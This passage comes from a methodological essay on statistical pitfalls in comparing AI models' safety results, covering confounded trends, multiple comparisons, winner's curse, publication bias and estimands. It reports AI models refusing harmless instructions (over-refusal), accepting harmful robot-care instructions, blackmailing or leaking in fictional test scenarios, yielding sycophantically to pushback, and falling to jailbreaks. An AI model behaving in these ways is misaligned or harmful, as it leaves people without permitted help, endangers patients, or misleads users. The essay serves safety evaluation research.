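| B | | 40% | 42% | 44% | |
| C | | | 20% | 22% | 24% |

A regression over the nine models gives a slope of −9 points per year, so newer models are safer on average. But every developer's models got worse by 2 points a year. The average improved only because the developers who started later had much safer models.

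To separate the two patterns, the analyst splits each release date into the family's average date and the model's distance from it:

failure rate = intercept + W × (release date − family's average date) + B × family's average date + family term + model term + sampling error

W is the within-family slope, here +2 points per year, and B is the between-family slope, here −20. An ordinary regression mixes them:

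overall slope = (S_W × W + S_B × B) / (S_W + S_B)

S_W measures how much release dates vary within families, as a sum of squares, and S_B measures how much the families' average dates vary. Both are 6 in the example, which gives (12 − 120)/12 = −9. Adding a family term without splitting the date moves the overall slope toward W by an amount that depends on the estimated variance between families.

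Readers will probably take "newer models are safer" to mean W, the change from one model to its successor. But the data may mostly reflect B, which is much harder to estimate when there are few families.

### The robot-care study

Nakao and Takemoto's study of 72 models supports claims about both model classes and trends over time. The models accepted harmful instructions for a hospital robot at rates from 6.3% to 98.1%, with a mean of 54.4%. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

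That gap is far too large to be chance error in the rates. However, all 26 proprietary models come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the comparison is better evidence about those three companies than about proprietary models in general. Google is the only company with several models in both groups. Its Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its open-weight Gemma models 64.4%, so a large gap remains even within one developer. Some of that gap may be due to size, because Gemma models are small enough for people to run themselves.

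The study has a better design for another class, models with extra medical training. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of them with the general-purpose models they came from, which holds the base model and its size constant. The medical versions averaged 3.4 points lower, but only seven of the 14 were lower, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). The direction varied by developer, with the UltraMedical models consistently safer than their originals and Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models less safe. These results don't support a general claim about medical models, but they suggest that some ways of training them are safer than others.

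Newer models had lower violation rates, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across all 72 models. The correlation was −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight models. Both are weaker than the overall correlation, which suggests that part of the trend comes from the proprietary models being both newer and safer.

Nakao and Takemoto then regressed violation rate on size (on a log scale), release date and model family for 45 open-weight models from four families. A one standard deviation increase in size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4), and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13.0 points lower (8.5 to 17.6). A second regression, on the 12,150 individual responses, gave similar results, with a model one standard deviation newer having about half the odds of a violation.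 This second analysis is a useful check on the method, but it adds little evidence about the trend because it uses the same 45 models.

The regression estimated zero variance between families. Nakao and Takemoto take this to suggest that size and recency explain most of the differences between families, and that the gap between families will probably narrow as developers replace small and old models. They also warn that the zero is only suggestive because the analysis has just four families. That warning deserves more weight than the prediction, because even if the true standard deviation between families were 7 points, roughly one study in six with four equal families would give an estimate of zero. It would happen more often here, because the slopes for size and date can absorb part of the difference.

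With the family variance at zero, the regression becomes an ordinary one that treats the 45 models as unrelated, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Its slopes also mix W and B. Seventeen of the models are Llama models, all from the 2024 Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series or medical versions of them, and all had violation rates above 60%. A slope that compares these with newer Qwen and Gemma models could just as easily reflect the difference between Meta and its competitors as progress over time. Nakao and Takemoto report that violation rates fell consistently over time in the Claude and GPT families, but less clearly or unevenly in Gemini and Qwen.

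Even if the slopes are right, they predict individual models' violation rates poorly. The residual standard deviation is about 15 points, so a model of average size and date could easily have a rate anywhere from 40% to 98%. The linear trends also can't continue for long, because a model three standard deviations larger and newer than average would have a predicted rate below zero.

### A trade-off that appears only within families

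Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and measured over-refusal, the share of harmless instructions that a model refused. Across all 72 models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with the violation rate (−0.10), but the correlation was −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models. In those two families, the models that refused harmful instructions more often also refused harmless ones more often.

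Both results can be true because models differ in how well they tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, as well as in how cautious they are. Llama-3.2-3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, more than any other model, and still accepted more than 60% of the harmful ones. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart does badly on both measures, and a few such models can hide a trade-off that exists among better ones. Claude models differ less in this ability, so caution accounts for more of the variation among them.

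The evidence for the trade-off is modest. Nakao and Takemoto examined these two families after noticing high over-refusal in some of the models. They call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. With seven models per family, the intervals run from roughly −0.40 to −0.99 for Claude and from −0.15 to −0.97 for Gemini. A hospital choosing among all 72 models can look for one that does well on both measures, since the overall correlation suggests that it need not give up one for the other. But a developer making an existing Claude or Gemini model more cautious has reason to expect more needless refusals.

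### Capability and the choice of roster

Newer and larger models are usually more capable, so an apparent safety trend may only be a capability trend. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early case for checking this. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models and correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, including ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations (correlation 0.82), and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions (0.81). On three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), more capable models did somewhat worse, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

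The models were from the generation of Llama 3 and Mixtral, so these figures are dated. The check is still worth doing, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* found in July 2026 that its result can depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. The audit covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Its benchmarks included R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge the safety of an agent's recorded actions, and AgentHarm, which tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks itself. As mentioned earlier, the correlation between these two measures went from −0.64 across the first seven models to +0.02 across 18. Among the first seven, models that were better at recognising harmless records tended to complete more of the harmful tasks.

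Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. If two scores are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n models has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. About a quarter of samples of seven would then show a correlation beyond ±0.5 by chance. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations that large. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, since it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time.

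The audit also compared models' capability with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. It measured capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Across the first 21 models, more capable models tended to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40.

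The data don't establish that the relationship has disappeared in newer models. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and the interval for the original correlation included zero (−0.85 to +0.09). The researchers also planned each stage of the expansion after seeing earlier results, and the 40 models include the 21 that prompted the question. The mix of developers doesn't explain the change, because subsets of the larger roster that matched the original mix of developers had a median correlation of −0.17.

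For each of the six developers with at least four models, the researchers then measured the correlation between capability and safety. A positive correlation means that the developer's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
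| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The correlations average close to zero, but no single developer's correlation is near that average. Some of this variation is certainly due to chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, like Mistral's, arises by chance one time in 12. OpenAI and Anthropic may really differ from the rest, but this table has too little data to prove it.

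Differences between developers are easier to see. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok-4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%, although the three models have similar capability scores. At least on this roster, a model's developer is a better guide to its safety than its capability score, but knowing the developer is not enough to identify which of its practices are responsible.

### Comparing a model with its successor

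The most direct way to study a trend is to test successive releases from the same developer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) did this for four developers. Professional red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts, half with images. People who didn't know which model they were judging rated how harmful each response was. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that got a harmful response.

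| Earlier model | Later model | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |

The average rate rose by 1.5 points, which doesn't match the change for any of the four developers. GPT's change also differed by prompt type. Its rate tripled on prompts with images, from 9% to 27%, and fell slightly on text prompts, from 30% to 26%.

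The prompts stayed the same, but the panel of raters changed from 17 people for the earlier models to 12 for the later ones. If the second panel was stricter, every later model would look worse. Ford and colleagues' regression allows for differences between raters, which makes its comparisons between earlier and later models less precise. The standard error for comparing GPT-4o with another early model is about 0.06 on the log-odds scale, but for comparing it with a later model it is 0.24.

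A change in the panel's strictness can't easily explain why two developers' rates rose and two fell. If the new panel shifted every rate by about the same amount, that shift cancels when one developer's change is subtracted from another's. GPT and Claude got worse by about 15 points relative to Pixtral and Qwen, and this comparison is more trustworthy than any of the four changes on its own. One likely reason for the relative worsening is that the newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer outright refusals than their predecessors. The study can't separate the effect of model generation from other differences between the models. Pixtral Large, for example, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

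Google's Gemma models show why two releases are not enough to establish a trend. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, the attack success rate was 21.3% for the first generation, followed by the 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% reported earlier for Gemma 2, 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to all four rates falls by about 1.2 points per generation, so an analyst could report slow, steady improvement even though the rate rose by 15 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and then fell by 21 points in Gemma 4.

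With three runs per model, even complete separation between two generations gives a p-value of 0.10, so the study does not claim statistical significance. A simpler test supports the pattern, though: when the researcher sent 400 harmful requests without optimising them, the rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. The cause is unclear. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, which may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 accepts images too and did best. The tested models also grew with each generation, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so a regression on these four models could not separate the effect of size from that of release date.

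The total does not show how the models' failures changed by type of attack. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the success rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime attacks, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation attacks. The claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3 is reasonable for this test as a whole, but it is much stronger for cybercrime than for misinformation.

### Rosters that change and tests that age

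The average failure rate across each year's models can change even if no developer's failure rate does. Suppose one developer's models fail 10% of the time and another's fail 60%. If a tester includes five models from each developer in 2025, the average is 35%. If the 2026 sample has eight models from the first developer and two from the second, the average falls to 20%. Keeping the mix of developers fixed, or giving each developer the same weight every year, removes this effect.

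Old proprietary models are also more likely to be missing from a study than old open-weight ones, because a company can withdraw a proprietary model at any time, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep testing it. The older models in a study therefore tend to be open-weight. These often have higher failure rates, which makes newer models look safer. Nakao and Takemoto's study includes open-weight models from early 2024, but its Claude models start with Claude 4 and its Gemini models with Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. OpenAI is the only company whose older proprietary models are in the study. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so OpenAI's older models may have been no safer than the open-weight ones, but the study can't show whether this was also true of Anthropic's and Google's.

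When testers evaluate a model some time after its release, the developer may already have updated it or added filters, in which case the result belongs at a later point on the time axis than the release date. The analyst should record the test date and the exact version as well as the release date.

A fixed set of prompts makes results comparable, but the test gets easier to pass as developers train against published attacks. In the Gemma study, attacks that a search algorithm developed against one generation rarely worked on another. Gemma 2 gave harmful responses to 19.0% of the attacks developed against it, while Gemma 3 did so for at most 6.7% of those developed against any other generation. A tester who reused the Gemma 2 attacks would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, but new attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time.

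Repeating the search for each model avoids this, but then the models face different prompts, and the result depends on how much effort goes into the search. The best solution is to use both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh search. The fixed set shows whether known weaknesses remain, and the fresh search shows how easily an attacker can find new ones. If their results differ, the fresh search better indicates what an attacker could achieve.

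### How the UK AI Security Institute words its trends

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. Its most quoted safety result compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request) for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as much effort.

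The Institute describes this figure as a difference between two models and limits it to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. It adds that progress on safeguards "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. The Institute also found similarly large differences between recent models from different providers, so a comparison of two systems can't show whether the extra hours came from six months of progress or from one developer's greater effort.

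Other accounts left out some of these limits. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, noted that protection varies across companies but said that "huge strides are being made". Computer Weekly wrote that the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", which presents a comparison of two systems as a trend.

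For capabilities, the Institute mostly plots the best score so far, and it warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. A best-so-far line can never fall, and it tends to rise even if models aren't improving. If every new model's score came from the same bell curve, the best of five models would on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 would be 2.0 above it. The line is suitable for tracking what the most capable system can do, which is the Institute's main concern with dangerous capabilities. It isn't evidence about the typical model, and a best-so-far line for safety would describe only the safest model.

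The Institute also discloses in the report that it dated models by their first release but tested later versions of some models from before 2025, so the charts may understate how fast capabilities improved. It found that GPQA scores, used as a measure of capability, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. The weak correlation is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, since the analysis has no measure of effort.

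### What each design can support

| Design | A claim it can support | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two classes | These open-weight models failed more often than these proprietary ones | Developer, size, date, filters |
| Pairs that share a base model | This kind of extra training raised or lowered the failure rate in these pairs | Other changes made in the same training |
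| One regression on release date | Newer models in this roster failed less often | Which developers released models when |
| Separate slopes within and between families | Developers' later models failed less often than their own earlier ones | Size and capability, which also grow over time |
| Two releases from one developer | This model did better or worse than its predecessor on this test | Judges, prompts or versions that changed between tests |

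To claim that developers are making their models safer, an analyst should estimate the change for each developer, then pool the changes. Testing the old and new models at the same time, with the same prompts and judges, rules out several rival explanations. This requires access to the old models, so developers could help by keeping them available to testers after withdrawing them from sale.

Pooling the changes also shows how imprecise an average over a few developers is. The four changes in Ford and colleagues' study have a mean of +1.5 points and a standard deviation of 8.7. With a t multiplier of 3.18, the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −12 to +15 points. If changes vary this much in general, a study would need around 25 developers to have a good chance of detecting an average improvement of 5 points. Few safety studies include that many. A claim about named developers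 is much easier to support, because testers can add prompts and raters to estimate each developer's own change as precisely as the budget allows.

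## Many comparisons and selective reporting

A study of 72 models allows 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairwise comparisons. If all 72 had the same true failure rate, tests at the 5% level would still produce about 128 significant differences. Similarly, checking whether a new system prompt changes the behaviour of 20 models on five benchmarks takes 100 tests, and about five will be significant even if the prompt has no effect. If a researcher reports only those five, the prompt will appear to work.

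### Correcting a list of p-values

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 100 independent tests at the 0.05 level of effects that don't exist, it is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

Suppose a tester measures the effect of one added sentence on six models and gets the p-values below. Each of the three common corrections compares these p-values with its own thresholds.

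| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six p-values are significant without correction. Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests, and only the first p-value passes. Holm takes the p-values from smallest to largest, divides 5% by the number of tests remaining at each step, and stops at the first failure, so three pass. Both methods keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%, and Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity.

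Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies the Bonferroni threshold by each p-value's rank, finds the largest p-value that passes, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. Here, four pass. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* tested 141 hypotheses about AI models trained on biological data, of which 84 survived Benjamini-Hochberg and 67 survived Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg's looser standard suits a first screen for dangerous models, where a false alarm leads only to a retest. Holm is better for the few claims that will go in a report's summary.

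Tests on related models, or on the same prompts, are seldom independent. The expected number of false positives stays the same, but they cluster, so one study may have none and another twenty. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains that Bonferroni and Holm need no assumption about how the p-values are related. Both become stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If the six tests above were really one test repeated six times, Bonferroni would hold the familywise error rate at 0.8% instead of 5%.

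Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons between pairs of models don't clearly meet either condition, because a lucky score for model B shrinks its gap to a better model and widens its gap to a worse one. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which *FDRestimation* describes as valid under arbitrary dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m for m tests. With six tests the divisor is 2.45, and only the first p-value in the table remains significant.

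### Which tests belong together

Every correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the analyst counts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, applied the Holm correction to three different groupings of its tests. One result, about the effect of position, was not significant when the group included every contrast in the paper, but it was significant when the group included only one primary test per model for each question. The paper adopts the narrower group, arguing that a finding shouldn't lose significance because somebody replicated it. That is reasonable, but the argument would be stronger if the grouping had been chosen before the results were known. Reporting all three groupings at least lets readers judge for themselves.

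*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a sensible rule that a correction for multiple comparisons should group together the tests from which a researcher could have picked the most favorable result. Under this rule, a single contrast chosen before the experiment needs no correction.

A tester can also abuse Benjamini-Hochberg by adding tests that are certain to succeed, which loosens the thresholds for the rest. If the tester added six obvious effects with tiny p-values to the table, the p-value of 0.045 would become the eleventh smallest of twelve. Its threshold would rise to 0.0458, and it would pass. Holm's method would still give the same results for the original six.

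### The case for shrinkage instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model makes corrections for multiple comparisons mostly unnecessary. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. Classical corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other, which makes large differences between them rarer.

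If two models' estimates each have sampling variance v, and the models' true values have variance τ², partial pooling multiplies the test statistic for their difference by 1/√(1 + v/τ²). The factor is close to 1 when τ² is large relative to v and close to 0 when most of the spread in the estimates is sampling noise. The correction therefore depends on the data, whereas Bonferroni's depends only on the number of tests.

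Gelman and colleagues simulated coaching programmes at eight schools, with true effects that varied less than the measurement error. With the classical method, 7% of all pairwise comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical analysis, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the classical analyses and 5% of the hierarchical ones.

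Suppose the failure rate of each of the 72 models has an independent standard error of 3.05 points, roughly what 270 prompts give, and the true rates follow a bell curve. A gap between two models must reach 8.5 points to be significant without correction, and 18.4 points with a Bonferroni correction for all 2,556 pairs. The table gives the expected number of significant pairs, treating τ as known.

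| Standard deviation of true rates | No correction | Of these, wrong direction | Bonferroni | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.8 points | 2,120 | 2 | 1,640 | 2,120 |
| 1 point | 160 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The Bonferroni correction works as well as partial pooling when models hardly differ, but when they differ greatly, it discards about 480 differences to avoid two errors. Partial pooling, the method Gelman and colleagues recommend, is better for comparing many similar models on one measure.

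Their argument requires exchangeable effects, which they acknowledge are hard to arrange when comparisons have more structure. They wouldn't treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and racial group as 120 interchangeable effects. A study of models, languages and kinds of harm has the same difficulty. The method also needs enough models to estimate τ. If the software estimates τ as zero, all differences between the models' estimated effects disappear. If the estimate of τ is too high, the effects are shrunk too little to give much protection against false findings.

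Partial pooling can also create a significant result for a model whose own data show no effect. Suppose the pooled effect of a sentence is 8.5 points, τ is 2, and one model's own estimate is 0 with a standard error of 4. Partial pooling moves that model's estimate to 6.8, with an interval from 3.3 to 10.3, so the sentence now appears clearly harmful to it. That conclusion is correct if the model is like the others, but wrong if its developer trained it to ignore such sentences.

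A hierarchical model cannot account for analyses left out of it. Gelman and colleagues discuss a paper reporting that very attractive parents had more daughters (52%, against 44% for other parents). They count 20 comparisons the researcher could have made with the same survey. In that case they accept that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea", because real differences in sex ratio are tiny. An AI tester who tries several judges or prompt sets and reports only one has the same problem.

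### A study that names its headline tests

Huang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how such choices were made. The study tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 short exchanges. Each exchange repeated a question and the model's earlier answer, then added one line of pushback from the user and asked for a final answer. A matched control left out the pushback. The effect of a line is the rate at which the model changed its answer after it, minus the rate in the control.

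Some pushback lines stated the opposite opinion ("I'm certain this was wrong") and others only disputed the answer ("I don't think your answer is right"). On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.1, while a mild dispute moved GPT-5-mini by 4.7 points and Haiku by 21.7. Across ten models, the rankings from opinion lines agreed well with each other, as did those from dispute lines, but the average correlation between the two kinds was −0.01. A researcher who chose the pushback after seeing the data could therefore make either GPT-5-mini or Haiku look like the more sycophantic of the two.

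Huang names nine headline tests and applies the Holm correction to them, and all nine pass. The paper gives an interval for every other number but does not claim that any of those results survives correction. Huang also discloses choosing the nine after a first analysis had produced their estimates, and notes that Holm "controls multiplicity among the nine, not their selection".

This admission matters less here because the uncorrected p-values were the smallest the resampling could produce, about 0.0005 or less, and each would remain significant after Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. Huang also repeated the comparison of rankings on 80 new questions with reworded pushback. The gap between agreement within each kind of line and agreement across kinds fell from 0.86 to 0.65, but its interval (0.44 to 0.78) stayed well above zero. The new data are better evidence than any correction because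 they weren't used to choose the hypothesis. However, they don't cover all nine tests, and the intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

### The safest and the worst model

Selecting the best or worst score from many models introduces a bias called the winner's curse, even when each individual estimate is unbiased. Suppose 20 models all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each is tested on a different set of 200 prompts. Each score then has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. On average, the lowest and highest of the 20 scores are each about 1.9 standard errors from the true rate, so the "safest" model will score about 6% and the "worst" about 14%. If the models shared prompts and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap would shrink from 8 points to 5.6.

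It can also make useless fixes look effective. If the developer of the worst model releases a patch that does nothing, a retest on new prompts will on average give 10%, an apparent improvement of 4 points.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the bias on public leaderboards. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models on that sample, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. Each sample has fewer tasks than the benchmark because ordinary resampling handles near-ties badly. The method then rescales the result to the full number of tasks.

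On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered this to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group, whose order the benchmark can't determine, using ranges of plausible ranks that cover 80% of the resampled rankings. With more cautious ranges that cover 95%, the group grows to 24.

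Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for an instruction-following test with 81 models and only 50 tasks. To check the method, winners were chosen on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 after adjustment, so the method removes most of the bias but not all.

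None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety, but the same statistics apply to failure rates. The bias should be largest in safety tests with few prompts and many closely matched models. A tester who wants to name the safest or least safe model can avoid it by running several models from each end of the ranking on fresh prompts and reporting only the new scores.

### Variants that nobody sees

Readers can allow for the winner's curse only if they know how many models competed. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

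They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margins of error, so a developer who could withdraw the lower score would gain 17 points by luck alone.

Picking the best variant inflates the score less when the variants are similar, because their scores rise and fall together. Among 27 equally good variants with unrelated errors, the best score will exceed the true score by about 2.0 standard errors on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.71, the excess is about 1.1. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants may require the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can see neither the variants nor their correlation, so Yang and Chen report how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand under different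 assumed correlations.

One study of the Open LLM Leaderboard examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked just above another's, and 391 of those leads lacked statistical support even with no hidden variants. The study suggests that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed that set before getting any feedback. Leaderboards would then publish a curve showing how many hidden variants a lead could withstand at each assumed correlation.

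Developers may well choose among versions of a model partly by their safety scores. This is sensible, but the winning version's score on the test used to choose it will overstate its safety. Its published failure rate should come from a different set of prompts.

### Studies that never appear

Publication bias is the same problem at the level of whole studies. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, a meta-analysis of published papers will overstate the effect. The usual check is a funnel plot, which places each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical one, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, forming a symmetrical funnel. A gap on one side near the bottom suggests that small studies with unwelcome results are missing.

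*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between persuasive messages from language models and from people, taken from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the language models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and I² was 76%.

Two checks for publication bias gave different results. Egger's test, which checks whether effects change systematically with standard error, found significant asymmetry in the funnel plot (p = 0.018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the plot, added none. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of bias is low. They attribute the asymmetry mainly to one small study, whose large effect was probably due to its personalised messages.

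That explanation is plausible, but 12 very different effects are too few for either check to be reassuring. It's also unclear which direction any bias would take, since journals might welcome a finding that AI out-persuades people or that it can't. Some evidence was missing because four papers lacked the necessary statistics and their authors didn't supply enough when asked.

Hölbling and colleagues' results for moderators, the features that might explain why effects differ, depended on the choice of regression. The language model, the style of conversation and the topic were not significant in separate regressions, but all three were significant in a combined regression, which explained 82% of the variance between studies. GPT-3 models were slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models in the separate regression (−0.06) but significantly more persuasive in the combined one (+0.22). The combined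 regression estimates five differences and an intercept from 12 effects, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. They call the moderators predefined but the analyses exploratory, so it isn't clear how much of the analysis they had planned.

Funnel plots are of little use when one team tests every model. Failure rates near zero have smaller standard errors, so the plot can be lopsided without any bias. The team might also leave out models, conditions or whole experiments, and most of those omissions wouldn't show up in a funnel plot.

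### What to fix in advance

The best protection against selective reporting is to write down the main choices and deposit them with a date before seeing results. The plan should list the models, or at least the rule for choosing them, such as every model that eight named developers offer on a given day. It should also cover what happens if a provider withdraws a model partway through. Huang added GPT-6 Astra after choosing the headline tests and kept it out of nearly all the cross-model statistics, which is a good way to handle a model added late.

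The plan should also name one primary contrast and specify its prompts, judge, scale and pooling method. In the six-model example, a team could have reported an average effect of 12.2 points with a common-effect analysis, 8.4 with random effects, or 6.0 after dropping the sixth model. Each figure is defensible, so readers need to know which analysis the team chose beforehand.

The list of moderators should be short and state the expected direction of each one's effect. If a team tests five moderators that are unrelated to the effect size, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be statistically significant. With few models, even one or two moderators may be too many to estimate well.

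Exclusion rules should cover crashed runs, blocked prompts and answers that the judge can't classify. These can affect one condition more than another, so the plan should include a check on how much they change the results. Where pushback changed the share of unusable replies by more than two percentage points, Huang counted all of them as one outcome and then as the other, and the main results for fixed-format answers did not change direction.

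Registration doesn't guarantee that a team follows its plan. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a Holm correction, but its analysis code left it out. The paper reports the omission as a deviation and applies the correction afterwards, which changes none of the registered conclusions. Without the registration, readers couldn't have known that a correction was missing.

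Testers with a plan can still explore freely on half of their prompts, register the most interesting result, and test it once on the other half. This is much easier with AI models than with patients, who can't repeat a trial as if they had never taken part. But new prompts confirm a result only for the models already tested.

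## When a cross-model average says something about risk

A research team can plan every detail of its analysis in advance and still estimate a quantity that nobody needs. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. A reader who sees that models fail 0.59% of the time on average may want to know how much harm the models do, which one to avoid, or what to expect from the next release. Each question has its own estimand, and a good estimate of one can be a bad estimate of another.

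### One bad model in ten

Suppose testers measure, with no chance error, how often ten models help with harmful requests. Nine of them help 0.1% of the time and the tenth helps 5% of the time.

| Estimand | Question it answers | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | How often does a model picked at random fail? | 0.59% |
| Usage-weighted mean | What share of requests ends in a failure? | 0.15% if the bad model has 1% of use, 3.04% if it has 60% |
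| Worst model | What can someone get by choosing the model? | 5% |
| Chance of exceeding a threshold | How likely is a new model to fail more than 1% of the time? | One of the ten does |
| Expected harm | How much damage do the failures do? | Depends on use and severity |

The equal-weight mean is (9 × 0.1 + 5)/10 = 0.59%. It isn't close to any of the ten models' rates, since it is almost six times the rate of the nine good models and less than an eighth of the rate of the bad one.

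The usage-weighted mean multiplies each model's rate by its share of use and adds the products. If the bad model has 1% of use, the mean is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15%. If it has 60%, the mean is 3.04%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from how much each model is used.

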